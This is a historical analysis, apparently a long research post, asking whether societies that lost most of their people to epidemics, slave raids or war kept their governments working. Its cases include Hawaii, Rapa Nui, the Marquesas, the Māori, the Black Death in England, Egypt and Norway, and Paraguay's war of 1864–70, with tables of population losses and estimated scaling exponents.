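Most of the kingdom's decline was slower than in 1848. The native population fell from 71,019 in 1853 to 40,622 in 1890, about 1.5 percent a year. In 1852, a year without a major epidemic, officials registered 1,852 births and 2,822 deaths. This slow decline left the government plenty of time to train replacements for officials who died. Hawaii is therefore good evidence that a state can strengthen its institutions during a 90 percent decline that takes a century, but much weaker evidence about the effects of the sudden loss that Barnett had in mind.

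### Land, labour and the overthrow of 1893

The same decline weakened the kingdom against outsiders. The economist Sumner La Croix, quoted in the Punahou Bulletin's *Troubled Times*, connects the decline to changes in landholding. As tenants died, the chiefs' land went uncultivated and their incomes fell, which made them more willing to try commercial ventures that sold to foreign markets. Chiefs were also dying, and their estates passed to heirs or creditors.

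According to Images of Old Hawaiʻi, the Māhele gave land to the king, the government and the chiefs, all of it subject to the rights of the people who farmed it. Commoners could claim the plots they cultivated, but they received less than 1 percent of the kingdom's land. From 1850, foreigners could also buy land.

Sugar planters then needed more workers than the Hawaiian population could supply. Schmitt and Nordyke say the epidemics of 1848–49 were a major reason for the organised immigration of labourers, which began in 1852. An 1875 treaty let Hawaiian sugar into the United States duty-free, and exports grew about tenfold by 1890, mostly from plantations owned by foreigners or their descendants. Figures from the Office of Hawaiian Affairs imply that the native Hawaiian share of the population fell from 97 percent in 1853 to 45 percent in 1890. Depopulation had left room for newcomers, whom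 the scaling exponent does not account for.

The kingdom had been militarily weak long before then. George IV had promised to guard Hawaii from invasion, as the journalist Erin Blakemore notes. But in February 1843, when there were about 100,000 Hawaiians, a British naval captain, Lord George Paulet, seized the islands with a single warship. The Hawaiian king gave way under protest and appealed to London, and a British admiral restored him that July. In 1874 supporters of a losing candidate for the throne rioted in Honolulu, and the government needed American and British sailors to stop them.

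In 1887 an armed militia of mostly white residents forced King Kalākaua to accept a constitution that removed most of his powers and took the vote from many poorer Hawaiians. His sister and successor, Queen Liliʻuokalani, tried to replace the constitution in January 1893. Influential businessmen, many of them American or of American descent, then overthrew her, according to Stanford Geriatrics' *Historical Background*. The American minister in Honolulu had 162 sailors and marines brought ashore from a warship, and they took up positions near the palace.

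The queen had about 500 armed men and decided not to use them. She surrendered to the United States rather than to the businessmen, hoping that the US government would restore her as the British government had restored Kamehameha III. President Grover Cleveland asked the new government to step down, but it refused. The queen's forces gave up their weapons when she told them to, so her chain of command still worked on the day her government fell.

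Hawaiians could also still organise across the islands after the overthrow. In 1897 they collected more than 21,000 signatures against annexation by the United States, from a native population of about 40,000. The annexation treaty did not win enough votes in the Senate. In 1898, during the war with Spain, Congress annexed the islands by a resolution that needed only a simple majority.

A larger native population might have prevented the overthrow, because planters would have needed less foreign labour and the monarchy would have had more voters and soldiers. It could not have defeated a determined United States, which had warships and, in 1890, 63 million people, about 1,550 for every native Hawaiian. If there had still been 300,000 native Hawaiians, the ratio would have been 210 to 1.

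Tonga is a useful comparison because its monarchy survived. The Australian National University's *New data reveals impact of contact with Pacific nations* (2022) puts the population decline on Tonga's main island at 70 to 86 percent. One chief united the islands in the 1840s, and the constitution of 1875 banned land sales. Tonga accepted British protection in 1900 but kept its own king. The ban on land sales probably helped the monarchy survive, although Tonga also had no sugar boom and nothing the United States wanted as much as Pearl Harbor.

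### Rapa Nui and the loss of specialists

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, was too small and isolated to make up for its losses as Hawaii did. WorldHistory.us cites the anthropologist Grant McCall for a population of about 3,500 when Peruvian slave raids began in the early 1860s, and puts the number of captives at 1,000. The University of Hawaii's *Rapa Nui and Mangareva* puts it at 1,500. Most of the captives died in Peru or on the voyage. The few who came home brought smallpox, and missionaries counted about 2,000 people on the island in 1864.

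Only 111 people remained by 1877, according to the magazine Sapiens. Haas (2023) gives the same number for 1870 and the University of Hawaii gives it for 1872, but 1877 is the usual date. The population had fallen 97 percent from 3,500 in about fifteen years, a loss of about a fifth of the remaining people each year. Deaths account for only part of this loss, because Jean-Baptiste Dutrou-Bornier, a French businessman who turned much of the island into a sheep ranch, shipped many islanders to Tahiti and Mangareva.

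The raids also took people the community could not easily replace. Easter Island Travel's *History of Easter Island* says the captives included the king and the men who could read *rongorongo*, the island's script of small carved figures. Some wooden tablets survive, but nobody can read them. The new mission and conversion to Christianity may have hastened the loss, since survivors who knew part of the script had less reason to teach it.

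A smaller population is more likely to lose a skill altogether. Suppose ten people can read a script and 97 percent of the population disappears at random. The chance that all ten readers are gone is 0.97^10, or about 74 percent. If a larger society with 1,000 readers loses the same share, about thirty readers should remain, and the chance of losing them all is practically zero. The small society's chances are even worse if raiders seek out the most capable adults. Even if one reader survives, the skill may still be lost if he dies without teaching anyone.

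A similar argument applies to government, which needs a minimum number of people whatever share of the population has been lost. Suppose a state needs fifty full-time officials, guards and teachers, and feeding each of them takes ten households of five people. The state then needs 2,500 people to support all fifty. A kingdom of 300,000 that loses 90 percent of its people still has 30,000, twelve times the minimum. An island of 3,500 that loses the same share has 350, enough to feed seven of the fifty.

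This minimum viable size depends on what people expect from their government. A few hundred people can manage well with part-time leaders and no guards or courts, as Enriquillo's followers did on Hispaniola, but they can't run a customs service or keep a warship at sea. They may also be unable to protect themselves from hostile neighbours, which is why the 138 surviving Mandan joined the Hidatsa. The Rapa Nui couldn't do the same at home, because the nearest inhabited island was well over a thousand kilometres away.

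Haas describes the outcome as a social, political and cultural collapse. Dutrou-Bornier treated the island as his own until some of the islanders killed him in 1876. Chile annexed the island in 1888 after signing an agreement with a group of chiefs, and soon leased most of the land to sheep ranchers. So the survivors could still act together, but they no longer controlled their island. This looks like the coordination collapse Barnett had in mind, although slavers and a rancher caused much of what he attributed to disease.

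Rapa, a small island far to the west, fared better against the same slavers. *Emerging infectious diseases and the depopulation of French Polynesia* (Martin and Combes, 1996) reports that Rapa lost more than 90 percent of its people in at least three epidemics. By 1863 only a few hundred people lived there. *Slavers in Paradise* (1981), by the historian H. E. Maude, describes how the islanders captured a Peruvian slave ship and had it taken to the French in Tahiti. The few who remained could still defend themselves against one crew, but France took over Rapa within a few decades.

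### The Marquesas: a slow decline without a kingdom

Hawaii's slow decline gave its rulers time to build a state, but the population of the Marquesas Islands also declined slowly, and the islands never had a state. Clio gives a likely population of 50,000 to 90,000 in the late eighteenth century and little more than 2,000 in 1926, a loss of 96 to 98 percent. *Genetic characterization of populations in the Marquesas Archipelago* suggests there were 80,000 people at first contact. If that was the population in 1790, it fell by an average of 2.7 percent a year up to 1926, about the same as the Hawaiian average up to 1890 on Swanson's figures.

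Researchers disagree about how evenly these losses were spread over time. Penman and colleagues describe a single event in which the Marquesas lost between 20 and 70 percent of their people, followed by a slow recovery without similar crashes. Their simulation of an island of 1,000 people offers an explanation. The first outbreaks are virgin-soil epidemics, and later ones kill far fewer people because many adults have already survived the disease. The model produces this pattern even without inherited resistance.

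*Patterns of population decline following European contact and colonization* (Rallu 2022) attributes most of the Marquesan loss to steady decline from tuberculosis, sexually transmitted diseases and low birth rates. This explanation seems to fit the later decades better. Penman and colleagues compare each count with the one before, so years of gradual loss between two counts can look like one crash. In the better records from 1886 to 1926, the population fell by about 2 percent a year without major epidemics. Some earlier losses were faster, and Clio reports that the population halved between 1855 and 1873, a period that included a smallpox epidemic.

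Some Hawaiian chiefs already ruled whole islands before Cook arrived, while most Marquesan chiefs ruled a single valley. In 1842 a chief named Iotete claimed to be king of the island of Tahuata, and France took possession of the whole group after a military operation on his behalf, according to *History of the Marquesas*. Within months he was fighting the French. They abandoned their settlement on the largest island in 1859 and restored control in 1870, but no Marquesan ruler united the islands in the eleven years between. A slow decline evidently gives rulers time to centralise, but one of them must already be strong enough to begin.

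Political division may also have slowed the spread of disease. Martin and Combes argue that French rule broke down the barriers between tribes, so people travelled more between islands and spread leprosy and tuberculosis. By 1884 about 4 percent of Marquesans had leprosy. According to the Polynesian Voyaging Society's *Isles of Hiva*, the islands had too little flat land for large plantations, so planters never brought in large numbers of foreign workers. The Marquesans remained a majority in their islands and still lost their independence, which suggests that foreign labour was only one of several ways a shrinking people could lose control.

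### The Māori King movement

The Māori of New Zealand created a new joint institution in the middle of their population decline. A common estimate is that there were about 100,000 Māori when Cook arrived in 1769. Censuses found about 56,000 in 1858 and 42,000 in 1896, a loss of 58 percent since 1769, or an average of 0.7 percent a year. Disease caused much of the decline, and wars between tribes armed with muskets killed many thousands in the early nineteenth century.

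In the 1850s European settlers began to outnumber Māori and pressed them to sell land. In 1858 tribes that had never shared a ruler installed Pōtatau Te Wherowhero, a Waikato chief, as king. He had the *mana*, or standing, that the position required, according to NZHistory's *Māori King movement origins*. Scoop's *The kīngitanga movement* describes the aim as protecting Māori land and self-government. The movement therefore arose more from the growth of the settler population than from the Māori decline. Some tribes refused to join, and some later fought on the British side.

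Pōtatau died in 1860 and his son Tāwhiao succeeded him. When British and colonial troops invaded the Waikato in 1863, more than half of the main North Island tribes sent men to help defend it. The men took turns serving so that some could tend their crops at home, and together they built several long lines of earthworks. The British won, with around 12,000 troops and a full-time supply service.

*Māori King movement* recounts that after a defeat at Ōrākau in 1864, the king's followers withdrew into the territory of the Ngāti Maniapoto tribe, which became known as the King Country. The government confiscated more than a million acres of Waikato land. Tāwhiao and his allies kept colonial officials and settlers out of the King Country for almost twenty years. Tāwhiao made peace in 1881, and the region opened to the railway a few years later. The movement never regained most of the confiscated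 land, but it has filled its throne after every death, most recently in 2024.

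## Losses of a third to two thirds: the Black Death and Paraguay

The Māori lost 58 percent of their people over more than a century. The Black Death killed a third to a half of the people in much of Europe and the Middle East in about six years in the middle of the fourteenth century, and Paraguay may have lost more than half of its people in the war of 1864 to 1870. Neither loss was close to 90 percent, but both hit states that collected taxes and fielded large armies, and England kept good records throughout.

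These cases can show whether power starts to fall faster than population well before a society has lost 90 percent of its people. If the scaling exponent is as high as 3, the damage after a loss of half should be obvious in tax accounts. If a state that lost half its people kept about half its power, Barnett could still be right about a 90 percent loss, but only if power drops suddenly somewhere between those two levels of loss.

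### How many people the Black Death killed

The Black Death was an epidemic of plague, a bacterial disease of rodents that fleas pass to people. It spread through western Asia, North Africa and Europe between 1346 and 1353. Plague had been absent from Europe for about six centuries, so this was a virgin-soil epidemic.

Older textbooks often said that a third of Europeans died, but many recent estimates are higher. The historian John Aberth puts the share at 51 to 58 percent, according to Asimov Press. In *The Complete History of the Black Death* (2021), Ole Benedictow calls his own earlier figure of 60 percent cautious, although he grants that only England has a soundly based national rate, and an approximate one. Bruce Campbell's *The Great Transition* is more restrained. Monica Green, reviewing it in Inference, gives his figure for England as at least a third and says that Europe's population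 had halved by the 1380s, after several more outbreaks.

Deaths were also uneven. In *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of the deaths in pollen from lakes and bogs in 19 modern countries. Growing grain takes a lot of labour, so where half the people die, cereal pollen should fall and pollen from trees and wild plants should rise. Farmed land shrank dramatically in southern Sweden, central Italy and Greece, according to ScienceAlert. Catalonia and Czechia had no discernible change, and in Poland, the Baltic countries and central Spain cultivation increased. In a crowded region, survivors could have taken over the fields of the dead, so an unchanged pollen record is compatible with many deaths. But it is hard to see how cultivation could have grown in Poland if half the farmers had died.

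### England and France

Much of the evidence for English mortality comes from bishops' registers, which recorded when a new priest took over a parish. Historians use the dates to estimate how many priests had died. The registers also show that bishops kept filling parishes throughout the epidemic, though not always fast enough. In January 1349 the bishop of Bath and Wells told dying people to confess to a layman, or even to a woman, if they could not find a priest.

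Central government stopped for some months. Edward III called off the parliament due in January 1349 and did not hold another until 1351. The royal courts at Westminster abandoned their summer term in 1349 but sat again that autumn. The chancellor, John Offord, died in May, and Edward appointed a successor within about a month. Local courts hardly paused. In June 1349 the manor court at Walsham-le-Willows in Suffolk listed about a hundred tenants who had died that spring and began working out who should inherit their land.

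Tax revenue comes closest to a measurement of power. Since 1334 each English town and village had owed a fixed sum whenever parliament granted the main tax, about £38,000 in all. Parliament granted the tax for three years in 1348 and for three more in 1352. The crown went on collecting it during and after the plague, with some relief for the worst-hit places. If half the people had died and the total hardly changed, each survivor was paying about twice as much, and the exponent for this tax was close to zero. People could bear this partly because the Black Death left capital untouched, as van Bavel, Curtis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Disasters and History*. The survivors had inherited the land, animals and tools of the dead.

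The crown also tried to hold down wages. An ordinance of June 1349 and a statute of 1351 ordered people to work at the rates of 1346, and new local justices enforced them, fining more than 7,000 people in Essex alone in 1352. The government could still find and punish thousands of villagers three years after the epidemic, but wages rose over the following decades anyway because labour was scarce. Robert Palmer, in *English Law in the Age of the Black Death* (1993), argues that the emergency strengthened royal government, because the courts took on new powers to make people keep their obligations.

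People's willingness to obey had limits. Between the poll taxes of 1377 and 1381, the number of registered taxpayers fell by roughly a third, from about 1.36 million to 0.9 million, mostly because people hid from the collectors. When officials went looking for them, much of south-eastern England rebelled, and the rebels killed the chancellor. The government regained control within weeks but gave up poll taxes for a long time.

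The war with France had paused in 1347, before the plague arrived, and the two kings renewed the truce several times, but fighting never wholly stopped. Around New Year 1350 Edward secretly took a small force into Calais and defeated a French attempt to retake it. Major campaigns resumed in 1355, and the next year Edward's son captured King John II of France at Poitiers.

Edward took about 14,000 men to France in 1346 and had perhaps 26,000 outside Calais a year later. In 1359 he took about 10,000. If the population had halved, the exponent for his army is about 0.5 when measured from 1346 and 1.4 when measured from 1347. Neither comparison isolates the effect of population loss, because by 1359 Edward preferred smaller armies in which nearly everyone rode.

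France had suffered at least as badly as England, so the plague should have done little to change the balance of power between them. French government broke down only after the English captured King John at Poitiers, when Paris defied the crown and peasants rose in the surrounding country. This was ten years after the plague arrived and within two years of John's capture. From 1360 the crown taxed its subjects more regularly than before, at first to pay his ransom.

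Western European governments thus kept working through losses near those of Mexico in 1520, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer later used their experience to study how societies recover from disaster. In *The World the Plague Made*, which Prospect reviewed as *The bright side of the Black Death* (2022), James Belich connects the plague with Europe's later expansion overseas. Europeans had as much land and equipment for half as many people, so they had more to spend per head and more reason to invest in ships, guns and labour-saving machines. If Belich is right, a 50 percent loss eventually increased Europe's power. But the expansion came generations later, when many other things had changed, and the same plague had no such effect in Egypt.

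### Egypt, the Golden Horde and Norway

Plague reached Alexandria in the autumn of 1347 and killed perhaps a third to a half of Egypt's people. The Mamluks, a class of soldiers bought as slaves and trained for war, ruled Egypt and Syria under a sultan. A strong sultan, al-Nasir Muhammad, had died in 1341, and six of his sons had reigned and been replaced by the end of 1347. His descendants held the throne until 1382, usually under the control of army officers. This instability began before the plague, though the death of so many soldiers may have prolonged it.

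The damage to farming is easier to connect with the plague. Egyptian farmers relied on the Nile's yearly flood, which they directed through canals and held in basins behind earth dikes. Stuart Borsch examines the upkeep of this system in *Pandemic Disease in the Medieval World*, edited by Green (2015). A dike needs the same amount of earth each year however many people live behind it, and a single break can drain a whole basin. Suppose upkeep takes a tenth of the country's labour. After half the people die, upkeep takes a fifth of the remaining labour, and after nine-tenths die, all of it.

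Mamluk officers drew their incomes from villages they did not own and might soon exchange for others, so they had little reason to pay for long-term repairs. They pressed the survivors for more revenue, and many peasants fled. English landlords, whose heirs would inherit their estates, more often cut rents to keep tenants. Borsch estimates that Egypt's farm output fell by roughly two-thirds between the plague and 1500. If the population halved by then, the exponent for output is about 1.6, well above England's exponent for taxation. However, this decline took a century and a half of repeated plagues, and the estimate rests on scattered land surveys.

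The Mamluk state still functioned. It conquered the Armenian kingdom of Cilicia in 1375, captured the king of Cyprus in 1426 and survived until the Ottomans defeated it in 1516–17. An economy can evidently decline faster than its population while the state continues to issue orders, appoint officials and field armies.

The Golden Horde, the Mongol state that ruled the steppe from the Black Sea to Central Asia, is a better candidate for a coordination collapse. Plague struck its cities in 1346. In 1359 its khan died violently, and more than twenty rivals claimed the throne over the next two decades. Provinces began acting independently, and the prince of Moscow defeated one of the Horde's warlords in 1380. Uli Schamiloglu has argued since the 1990s that plague was a main cause. He points to shrinking towns and a sharp break in written records and inscriptions. Green names him as an exception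 among historians of the Mongols, few of whom have done original work on plague.

The timing makes plague a doubtful explanation for the Horde's political crisis. The chain of command still worked eleven years after the epidemic, when Khan Janibek conquered Azerbaijan in 1357. The crisis began with murders that wiped out most of the ruling line and left no obvious heir. The break-up of the Mongol states in Persia and China also cut into the trade that the khans taxed. Plague may have made the Horde's towns poorer and its factions harder to pay off. Nobody knows how many of the khans' subjects died, so we cannot estimate an exponent for the Horde.

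Barnett could cite Norway with more confidence. Records from Norway, England and Greece suggest that up to 60 percent of people died in the first wave, according to Prospect. By tradition, only one of Norway's bishops survived. The church filled the vacant posts, but land rents eventually fell to about a quarter of their former level, and many noble families became ordinary farmers. In 1380 Norway came under the same king as Denmark, and it did not have a separate government again until 1814. A royal marriage brought about the union, so the kingdoms might have stayed apart with a different heir. But Norway probably became the weaker partner because it had so few nobles left. England had many more landowners left after a similar loss, which again suggests that small polities fall to the minimum needed for self-government sooner than large ones.

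### Blame, and takeovers by outsiders

Barnett thought that people without a germ theory would waste their strength blaming one another for an epidemic. Many Europeans did, but this seldom destroyed a government. After rumours that Jews had poisoned the wells, crowds murdered them in hundreds of towns. Another chapter in Green's collection describes communal graves at Tàrrega in Catalonia, where archaeologists found victims with wounds to the skull. In Strasbourg, the city council tried to protect the Jews. The guilds overthrew it in February 1349 and carried out a massacre, but a new council governed the city in its place.

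In the comment thread *Is this a fair description of your disagreement re the 90% argument?*, Kokotajlo suggested checking whether small groups of outsiders took over large regions of Europe in the turmoil after the Black Death. He predicted that they mostly had not, but said that if this had happened a fair amount, he would accept it as good evidence that disease was very important.

His prediction holds for most of Europe. Bands of unemployed soldiers roamed France and Italy after 1350 and forced cities to pay them to leave, but they rarely stayed to rule. The clearest case of such a band seizing a region came earlier, in 1311, when no epidemic had weakened the region first. A few thousand mercenaries called the Catalan Company defeated the Duke of Athens, took over his duchy and kept it for more than seventy years.

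The Ottomans are the most serious counterexample. In the 1340s they were one of several small Turkish states in north-western Anatolia. John Kantakouzenos, who was fighting for the Byzantine throne, married his daughter to the Ottoman ruler, Orhan, and used Orhan's soldiers in Europe. Plague reached Constantinople in 1347, just after Kantakouzenos had won. In 1352 Orhan's son Süleyman occupied a fort on the European side of the Dardanelles. When an earthquake broke the walls of nearby Gallipoli in March 1354, his men moved in and refused to leave. Within about fifty years the Ottomans controlled much of the Balkans.

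Some of this resembles Mexico. A small outside force arrived as an ally in someone else's war and gained followers as it won, and pollen evidence places Greece among the regions that suffered most. But the civil war began in 1341, six years before the plague, and had already ruined the Byzantine treasury. The Serbian empire, the strongest Balkan state, broke up after its ruler died in 1355. The Ottomans were also close neighbours with a growing state behind them, and they did not take Constantinople until 1453. Nükhet Varlık, in Green's collection, argues that historians have paid too little attention to how plague affected the Ottomans themselves. If they lost as many people as the Byzantines, the plague did little to change the balance of power between them. The Ottoman foothold in Europe counts somewhat against Kokotajlo, but one partial case is well short of "a fair amount".

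His test is weaker than it looks because fourteenth-century Europe had no equivalent of the Spaniards. Everyone nearby could catch the plague, and no outsider had much better weapons, so few small groups could have taken over a large region, however weak its government. Neighbours who suffered unequally offer a closer comparison. Lithuania, where farming seems to have continued to grow, defeated forces of the Golden Horde around 1362 and took over Kyiv. It had been expanding before the plague, but these gains are what one would expect if a stricken power faced a rival that had escaped the worst.

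In the thread, Barnett cited the plague of Athens as an example of plague deciding the fate of empires. Thucydides, who survived the disease, reports that it killed 4,400 of the regular infantry and 300 cavalry, and historians often put total mortality at a quarter to a third. Athens still sent a great fleet to Sicily in 415 BC, fifteen years after the outbreak. Scholars disagree about what the disease was, despite a 2006 claim to have found typhoid DNA in victims' teeth. Another commenter suggested that the plague that began under the emperor Justinian in 541 stopped the Roman Empire from reuniting and later helped the first Muslim empires to rise. Green also thinks it may have weakened the empire profoundly. In 2019 Lee Mordechai, Merle Eisenberg and colleagues challenged this view because they found no sharp break in pollen, papyri, coins or inscriptions. Peter Sarris and others replied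 that such averages can hide a real crisis, and cited a law of 544 in which Justinian tried to stop workers from demanding higher wages. Justinian's armies completed the conquest of Italy in the 550s, after the first and probably worst outbreak, so the plague did not quickly destroy his power to act.

### How many Paraguayans died

Barnett contrasted epidemics with Paraguay's war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, which he said killed up to 90 percent of Paraguayan men. The war began in 1864 and ended in March 1870 with the death of Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López. The death toll is disputed because there is no reliable census for 1864 and the 1870 census is incomplete.

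Whigham and Potthast (1999), in *The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone*, estimated that Paraguay lost 60 to 69 percent of its 1864 population. They used a census that the new government ordered in September 1870 and that an army officer later found in the defence ministry's archive. District totals from local officials, with other figures for Asunción and the town of Pilar, came to 116,351 people. Whigham and Potthast added 25,000 to 50,000 for places with no returns, which gave 141,000 to 166,000. For 1864, they corrected the 1846 census for missing parishes and projected it forwards to get 420,000 to 450,000.

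Vera Blinn Reber had argued in 1988 that Paraguay lost no more than about 18 percent of its people. In *Comment on "The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone"*, Reber (2002) objected that only 30 of 95 districts had complete data in 1870, that the others had held 60 percent of the population before the war, and that refugees might have gone there. Whigham and Potthast (2002) replied in *Refining the Numbers* that many of the missing districts were forest camps, tiny villages or places López had evacuated. Even in the 1880s, three-quarters of Paraguayans lived between Asunción and Villarrica, and most of that area had returns, which answers much of Reber's objection about the missing districts.

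Her other objection is harder to answer. Paraguay's 1899 census counted 490,719 people, and the country had received few immigrants. The table gives the yearly growth needed to reach that number from each post-war estimate, including two intermediate ones. Kleinpenning (2002), in *Strong Reservations about "New Insights into the Demographics of the Paraguayan War"*, preferred a count of 221,079 that a German consul reported for January 1873. Prado (2022), in *Revisão, e algumas contribuições, ao debate da demografia paraguaia*, worked mainly from the later censuses.

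| Estimate | People in 1864 | People after the war | Loss | Yearly growth needed to 1899 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whigham and Potthast | 420,000–450,000 | 141,000–166,000 | 60–69 percent | 3.8–4.4 percent |
| Kleinpenning | 389,000–457,000 | 221,000 | 43–52 percent | about 3 percent |
| Prado | about 450,000 | about 261,000 | 42 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Reber (1988) | 286,000–318,000 | 261,000–293,000 | 9–18 percent | 1.8–2.2 percent |

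Growth of around 4 percent a year for three decades, without heavy immigration, is very hard to believe. Whigham and Potthast argue that births must have been unusually high, since Paraguay had several women for every man and a foreign army was present. A population with a large share of women of childbearing age can have more births per head for a while, but the effect should fade as the children grow up and the sexes come back into balance. Whigham and Potthast also suspect that the official in charge of the 1886 census inflated the count to attract investors, but that does not explain the high count in 1899.

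Reber's low estimate has problems too. She calculated her post-war figure by working backwards from 1899 at an assumed annual growth rate of 1.8 to 2.2 percent, so it was bound to fit the 1899 figure. Her estimate also allows for almost no deaths among women and children. In the 1870 returns, women between about 12 and 50 outnumbered men of the same age by four to one, whereas the ratio had been close to even before the war. If men of that age were a quarter of the population and nearly three-quarters of them were gone, their absence alone was a loss of 18 percent. Cholera, smallpox and hunger killed many other people. A total loss of about half fits the evidence best, although the 1873 count is doubtful. Whigham and Potthast found no mention of it in Paraguayan newspapers, and the traveller Keith Johnston noted that none of the local chiefs he met had spoken of it.

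### How long the army obeyed

López had 70,000 to 80,000 men in his camps in 1864, according to Prado. In May 1866 his army attacked at Tuyutí with about 23,000 men, and more than half of them were killed or wounded. Four months later his soldiers held their trenches at Curupayty and inflicted one of the allies' worst defeats of the war. The fortress of Humaitá, which blocked the river route to the capital, held out until mid-1868. In December that year the allies destroyed his main army, and in January 1869 they occupied Asunción.

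López escaped to the hills and raised another army of about 12,000, including many boys and old men. His workshops were still casting cannon. The allies broke this army too, in August 1869, and Whigham and Potthast write that the Paraguayan army had largely disintegrated by late that year. A few hundred followers were still with López when Brazilian cavalry killed him at Cerro Corá on 1 March 1870.

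Fear accounts for part of this obedience. López punished soldiers when the men beside them deserted, and in 1868 he had hundreds of suspected conspirators executed, including one of his brothers and the foreign minister. Fear can hold an army together only while enough officers carry out the punishments, so López's methods are evidence of a working chain of command, which his army seems to have kept until nearly all the men were gone.

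The civil administration also functioned sooner than one might expect. Reber doubted whether enough officials remained in 1870 to carry out a census, but Whigham and Potthast answered that the returns survive, on separate slips and in different handwriting. So within months of the war's end, dozens of local officials were following an instruction from Asunción to count their people and crops. Not every place could do so. A French traveller who visited the village of Ybytymí in 1872 found that the district chief was the only man there.

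Paraguay's power had fallen much further. Brazil and Argentina took about 156,000 square kilometres of territory it had claimed. Brazilian troops stayed until 1876, and the last Argentine troops left in 1878, according to Reber. The country remained independent largely because Brazil and Argentina each preferred a weak neighbour to a longer border with the other. In the 1880s the government sold enormous tracts of public land cheaply. Whigham and Potthast suggest it had little choice, because it needed revenue and too few people were left to work the land.

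The state lasted, however. In 1932 Paraguay went to war with Bolivia over the Chaco, a dry plain west of the Paraguay River. Bolivia had perhaps three times as many people, but by 1935 Paraguay had won most of the disputed land. This recovery came more than sixty years after 1870, when Paraguay had about twice as many people as in 1864, so it is little guide to what the country could do just after its losses.

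### Why losing mostly men is different

Paraguay's total loss understates the damage to its army because men died at a much higher rate than women. Before the war there were about 90 men for every 100 women. In the 1870 returns there were about 25 for every 100 among people aged about 12 to 50. If half the women of that age had also been lost, only about 14 percent of the men remained, close to Barnett's extreme figure. If 40 percent of all Paraguayans were left, an army that shrank in proportion to the number of men would have an exponent of about 2 relative to the whole population, even with every surviving soldier obeying every order. An epidemic that kills both sexes and all ages at similar rates would not produce this gap, so a high exponent is weaker evidence of failed coordination after a war than after an epidemic.

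Recovery also differs, because the number of births depends mainly on how many women are left. A population that has lost mostly men can grow again quickly, whereas an epidemic kills future mothers too. Paraguayan women had long done much of the farm work, and they kept the remaining households fed. *Country of Women?* (Alix-Garcia, Schechter and colleagues, 2020) found that districts with a greater shortage of men after the war still had more births outside marriage and more households headed by women generations later.

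Coordination was easier in Paraguay than in an epidemic because soldiers died over more than five years, and López could promote replacements between battles. An epidemic can strike a whole government at once. Barnett's own explanation, that Paraguayans knew who their enemy was, is less convincing, because López knew which armies were killing his people and still spent much of 1868 hunting for traitors among his officials.

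## Comparing the cases and separating death from conquest

The number of deaths alone does not explain which governments failed. Paraguay kept an army in the field until most of its men were dead, while the Taíno chiefdoms of Hispaniola disappeared more than a decade before the island's first known smallpox epidemic.

In the table below, "yes" means the polity passed the test in the years after its losses began, "partly" means the evidence is mixed, and a question mark means there is too little evidence to judge. The table omits the Golden Horde and the chiefdoms of the American Southeast because nobody knows how many of their people had died by the time they broke up.

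| Polity | Population loss | Tempo | Rivals hit? | Power before and after | Succession | Obedience | Resources | Joint action | Foreign rule or war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taíno chiefdoms, 1492–1514 | unknown | 22 years | Spaniards less | ruled the island; gone by 1504 | no | no | no | partly | invasion, forced labour |
| Aztec empire, 1520–21 | 10–50% | months | native rivals yes, Spaniards no | empire; besieged city | yes | partly | partly | yes | invasion |
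| Mexican altepeme, 1519–95 | 22–95% | 76 years | yes | local states; town councils | yes | yes | yes | yes | Spanish rule |
| Inca empire, 1520s–32 | a few to 50% | a few years | Spaniards no | one empire; two warring halves | no | yes | yes | yes | civil war, invasion |
| Andean communities, 1520–1620 | 67–93% | 100 years | yes | imperial provinces; lordships under Spain | yes | yes | yes | yes | Spanish rule |
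| Pueblos, 1600–80 | 57–72% | 80 years | Spaniards slightly | subject towns; independence | yes | partly | ? | yes | Spanish rule |
| Wampanoag, 1616–19 | 33–90% | 3 years | Narragansett hardly | about 3,000 warriors; submission | yes | partly | ? | yes | neither |
| Wendat, 1634–40 | 50–60% | 6 years | yes | confederacy; dispersed in 1649 | ? | yes | yes | yes, until 1649 | war |
| Haudenosaunee, 1634–40s | about 50% | 10 years | yes | league; larger league | ? | ? | ? | yes | war |
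| Mandan, 1837 | 93% | 3 months | Sioux much less | two villages; part of a shared one | partly | ? | ? | partly | raids |
| Catawba, 1682–1759 | about 90% | 77 years | colonists no | regional people; small reservation | yes | yes | ? | yes | slave raids, war |
| Hawaii, 1778–1890 | 80–96% | 112 years | local chiefs yes, foreigners no | rival chiefdoms; one kingdom | yes | yes | yes | yes | militia imposed a constitution in 1887 |
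| Rapa Nui, 1862–77 | 97% | 15 years | outsiders no | independent island; sheep ranch | no | ? | ? | partly | slave raids |
| Marquesas, 1790–1926 | 96–98% | 136 years | French no | valley chiefs; French rule | ? | ? | ? | ? | French rule |
| Māori, 1769–1896 | 58% | 127 years | settlers no | separate tribes; joint king, much land lost | yes | partly | yes | yes | settlement, war |
| England, 1348–50 | 33–58% | under 2 years | yes | little change | yes | yes | yes | yes | war with France |
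| Egypt, 1347–1500 | 33–50% | 150 years | yes | regional power; poorer regional power | partly | yes | partly | yes | none decisive |
| Norway, from 1349 | up to 60% | about a year at first | yes | kingdom; junior partner in a union | partly | ? | partly | ? | none |
| Paraguay, 1864–70 | 42–69% | 5 years | Brazil and Argentina much less | strong army; occupied country | yes | yes | yes | yes | war |

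Outright failures are rare, and most are failures of succession. On Hispaniola and Rapa Nui, outsiders had killed or carried off the leaders. The Inca had fought over the throne for generations before any European disease arrived. But many of the question marks are for peoples with very heavy losses, so some failures may have gone unrecorded.

### Exponents where something can be counted

Estimating a scaling exponent requires the same measure of power at two dates and a population estimate for each date. The Pueblos come close to meeting this requirement. Barrett counted 81 towns along the Rio Grande in 1600 and 31 in 1680, while the population fell from between 40,000 and 60,000 to about 17,000. With the lower starting population, the calculation is:

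- share of towns left = 31 / 81 = 0.383
- share of people left = 17,000 / 40,000 = 0.425
- *a* = log 0.383 / log 0.425 = 1.12

If the Pueblos started with 60,000 people, the share left is 0.283 and *a* is 0.76, so the drop from 81 towns to 31 was roughly in proportion to the fall in population. Yet the remaining towns drove out the Spaniards, which the Pueblos had never done when they had 81. The choice of measure affects the answer far more than the uncertainty about the population does.

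The same method gives the following ranges for other cases.

| Measure | Share of measure left | Share of people left | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| English royal tax, before and after the plague | about 100% | 42–67% | about 0 |
| Mexican settlements still listed, 1548–1646 | 75% | 5–16% | 0.1–0.2 |
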